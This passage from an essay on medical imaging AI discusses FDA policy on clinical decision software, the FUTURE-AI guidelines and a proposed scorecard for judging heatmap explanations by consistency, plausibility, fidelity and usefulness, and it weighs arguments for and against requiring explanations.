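A program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a report with a suggested diagnosis can benefit from the FDA's new policy. If the same program also analyses the image to produce the findings, it remains a regulated device. A vision-language model that analyses the X-ray itself is therefore a regulated device, even if it explains its output clearly.

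The mammogram software in the table, an invented example, shows what the FDA means by reviewing the basis of advice. The developer has trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and told users about its purpose and overall performance. A professional still can't review the basis of its advice, because she doesn't know which parts of the patient's records the software uses or which key variables influenced the recommendation. She also lacks details about the data, such as how breast density and ethnicity were distributed and whether the developer kept the training and test data separate. Of this missing information, only the key variables are the kind of explanation a heatmap is meant to give. The details about the data would let her judge whether the test results apply to her patients, which she couldn't learn from a heatmap.

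The FDA also wants recommendations to be based on information that the intended user can be expected to understand independently. Practice guidelines meet this requirement because the user can read them, but a model that relies on a sign of disease they have never heard of does not. In a similar example from the briefing, software that predicts heart disease from blood pressure, smoking and a blood test can benefit from the new policy, but not if it also uses genetic variants with no established relevance to the prediction.

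The exemption thus covers advice that the reviewer can check using her own knowledge. A model that may exceed her knowledge generally stays under the device rules, which can include FDA clearance or approval before sale. This division is sensible because it doesn't assume that she can verify such a model by inspection. But reviewers can still miss errors in advice they have the opportunity to check. In the experiment with CORA, most physicians who had been right at first gave up their answer when a source seemed to support the system's wrong one.

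The FDA takes part of this problem into account. Its guidance describes how automation bias can lead users to follow incorrect advice or fail to act because no prompt appeared. Because the bias increases under time pressure, the FDA doesn't consider software for urgent decisions reviewable, even if the reasons for its advice are clear.

### FUTURE-AI and the clinician's assessment

Guidelines for developers go further than either law in asking doctors to judge the explanations themselves. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Osuala and colleagues, 2021) gives recommendations for medical imaging based on the experience of five large European projects. The name stands for fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability, and the recommendations include a 55-point checklist. Under explainability, the paper recommends that clinicians assess explanations qualitatively.

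This kind of assessment assumes that clinicians can recognise a good explanation. They can report that a heatmap is confusing or marks the wrong organ, but if it marks an unfamiliar pattern in the right organ, they have little basis for judging it.

Lekadir and colleagues cite the early findings that models can detect race where experts can't, and worry that a model could use it as a shortcut in decisions where it is irrelevant. To detect such unfairness, they recommend that developers record attributes such as sex and ethnicity, compare measures such as the true positive rate (the share of ill patients whom the model detects) between groups, and keep checking after the model is in use. In practice, these attributes are often missing, because preparing and anonymising images can remove them.

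The comparison also depends on the reference standard. Lekadir and colleagues mention a study in which radiologists were less likely to detect breast cancer in patients from ethnic minorities or with low incomes. If the labels come from radiologists' readings, a model that misses the same cancers will appear equally accurate in every group. Biopsies and later follow-up could reveal the difference in accuracy, at least for patients who receive them.

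They also do not assume that more expertise always protects a reader, citing research on mammograms in which automated support improved the decisions of less skilled radiologists but worsened those of highly skilled ones. They recommend training users in a system's limitations and warning them about over-trust.

### A scorecard for explanations

Lago and colleagues propose a more systematic evaluation. All four authors work at the FDA, but their framework is a research proposal meant to start a discussion, and it sets no pass marks. A developer would fill in a card that describes the explanation method, its intended users and its known failures, and then report results on four criteria:

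- Consistency: whether the explanation stays similar when the image changes slightly, for instance through noise or a small rotation.
- Plausibility: for example, how far a heatmap overlaps with a lesion that radiologists have outlined.
- Fidelity: their word for faithfulness.
- Usefulness: whether it helps medical professionals do the task better or faster.

They tested the first three on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. Because software had generated the images, the researchers knew exactly where the lesions were. When they changed the radiation dose or rotated the image, the heatmaps changed noticeably, although the model's accuracy stayed stable. A radiologist who saw only one of these heatmaps would not have known how much of it depended on the dose.

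Lago and colleagues give an example that resembles the hospital's marker. A classifier separates sick from healthy patients by the patient information in the background of the image, and the heatmap correctly highlights that information. Because this heatmap is faithful but not plausible, they want developers to evaluate the two criteria independently.

The order they propose works against this. Developers would check consistency first, then plausibility, then fidelity, and medical experts would test the usefulness of only those explanations that passed all three. Under a strict threshold for plausibility, the heatmap that exposes the flawed classifier would fail before anyone measured its fidelity, as would a heatmap that correctly marked an undiscovered sign of disease. They chose this order to save experts' time. Checking fidelity before plausibility would save just as much, since software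 can compute both, and an implausible but faithful heatmap would then prompt someone to investigate the model.

Their evidence on fidelity should also be read with caution. To test a heatmap, they removed the region it marked most strongly and ran the model again. In one example the prediction didn't change but the heatmap changed a lot, and they take this as a sign of higher fidelity. But an unchanged prediction, by the logic of the deletion tests they describe, suggests that the model didn't rely on the region. The changed heatmap shows only that the heatmap depends on the image.

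The framework does not separately address models that have learned things the experts don't know. Researchers could still assess such a model fairly in the usefulness study by comparing the doctors' decisions with biopsy results or follow-up, because an explanation that seemed strange but led to better decisions would then count as useful.

### Whether to require explanations at all

Some critics think regulators should ask for evidence of performance instead. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, Alex John London (2019) argued that medicine already relies on many decisions whose basis is opaque. When knowledge of causes is incomplete, he considered explaining a result less important than verifying its accuracy. On this view, a doctor doesn't need to share the model's knowledge, so the argument also applies to models that outperform her.

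In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) objected to explanations that developers add after training. These come from a second procedure that approximates the model, so a doctor may feel she understands the model when she understands only the approximation. In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued that current methods can't support decisions about individual patients. They called for rigorous validation, including on external data, and warned against making explanations a condition for clinical use.

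Most later experiments on clinicians' decisions support this warning for heatmaps. Lack and colleagues' 2026 objection extends the criticism to written reasons.

Defenders of explanations reply that medicine needs more than accuracy. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, had already argued that leaving explanations out threatens core ethical values in medicine. One of their concerns was informed consent, since a patient can hardly agree to a decision that nobody can explain to her. But patients also consent to drugs whose mechanism is unknown, if they know the likely benefits and risks. An unfaithful heatmap would make consent worse, because the patient would agree on the basis of a false account. Consent is a reason to tell patients that a model was involved and how often it is wrong, but it is a reason to show them a heatmap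 only if somebody has established that the heatmap is faithful.

Accountability is a better reason. If a classifier misses a cancer, the hospital has to find out whether the model, the scan or the radiologist was at fault, and it can't learn that from accuracy figures for thousands of other patients. Lago and colleagues make the related argument in a recent paper that explainable systems are easier to debug, monitor, document and audit. Here too, the explanations have to be faithful. A misleading heatmap could shift the blame to the radiologist, who would appear to have approved the model's reasoning when she had only agreed that there was a hazy patch.

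Performance testing can't fully resolve the objection that test sets miss some faults, such as the tag that Sun and colleagues planted in both training and test images. Even validation at other hospitals can miss a shortcut that works there too. Explanations can suggest which fault to look for, as they did with the COVID-19 detectors, but someone still has to test each suggestion.

The two sides disagree less about using explanations to find hidden shortcuts than their titles imply. The critics mainly object to relying on an explanation for each patient, while finding shortcuts is a job for developers and auditors, ideally before any patient is involved. Lago and colleagues also distinguish these users. A rule could therefore require developers to use explanations to look for shortcuts and report what they tested, without requiring them to show a heatmap to every doctor.
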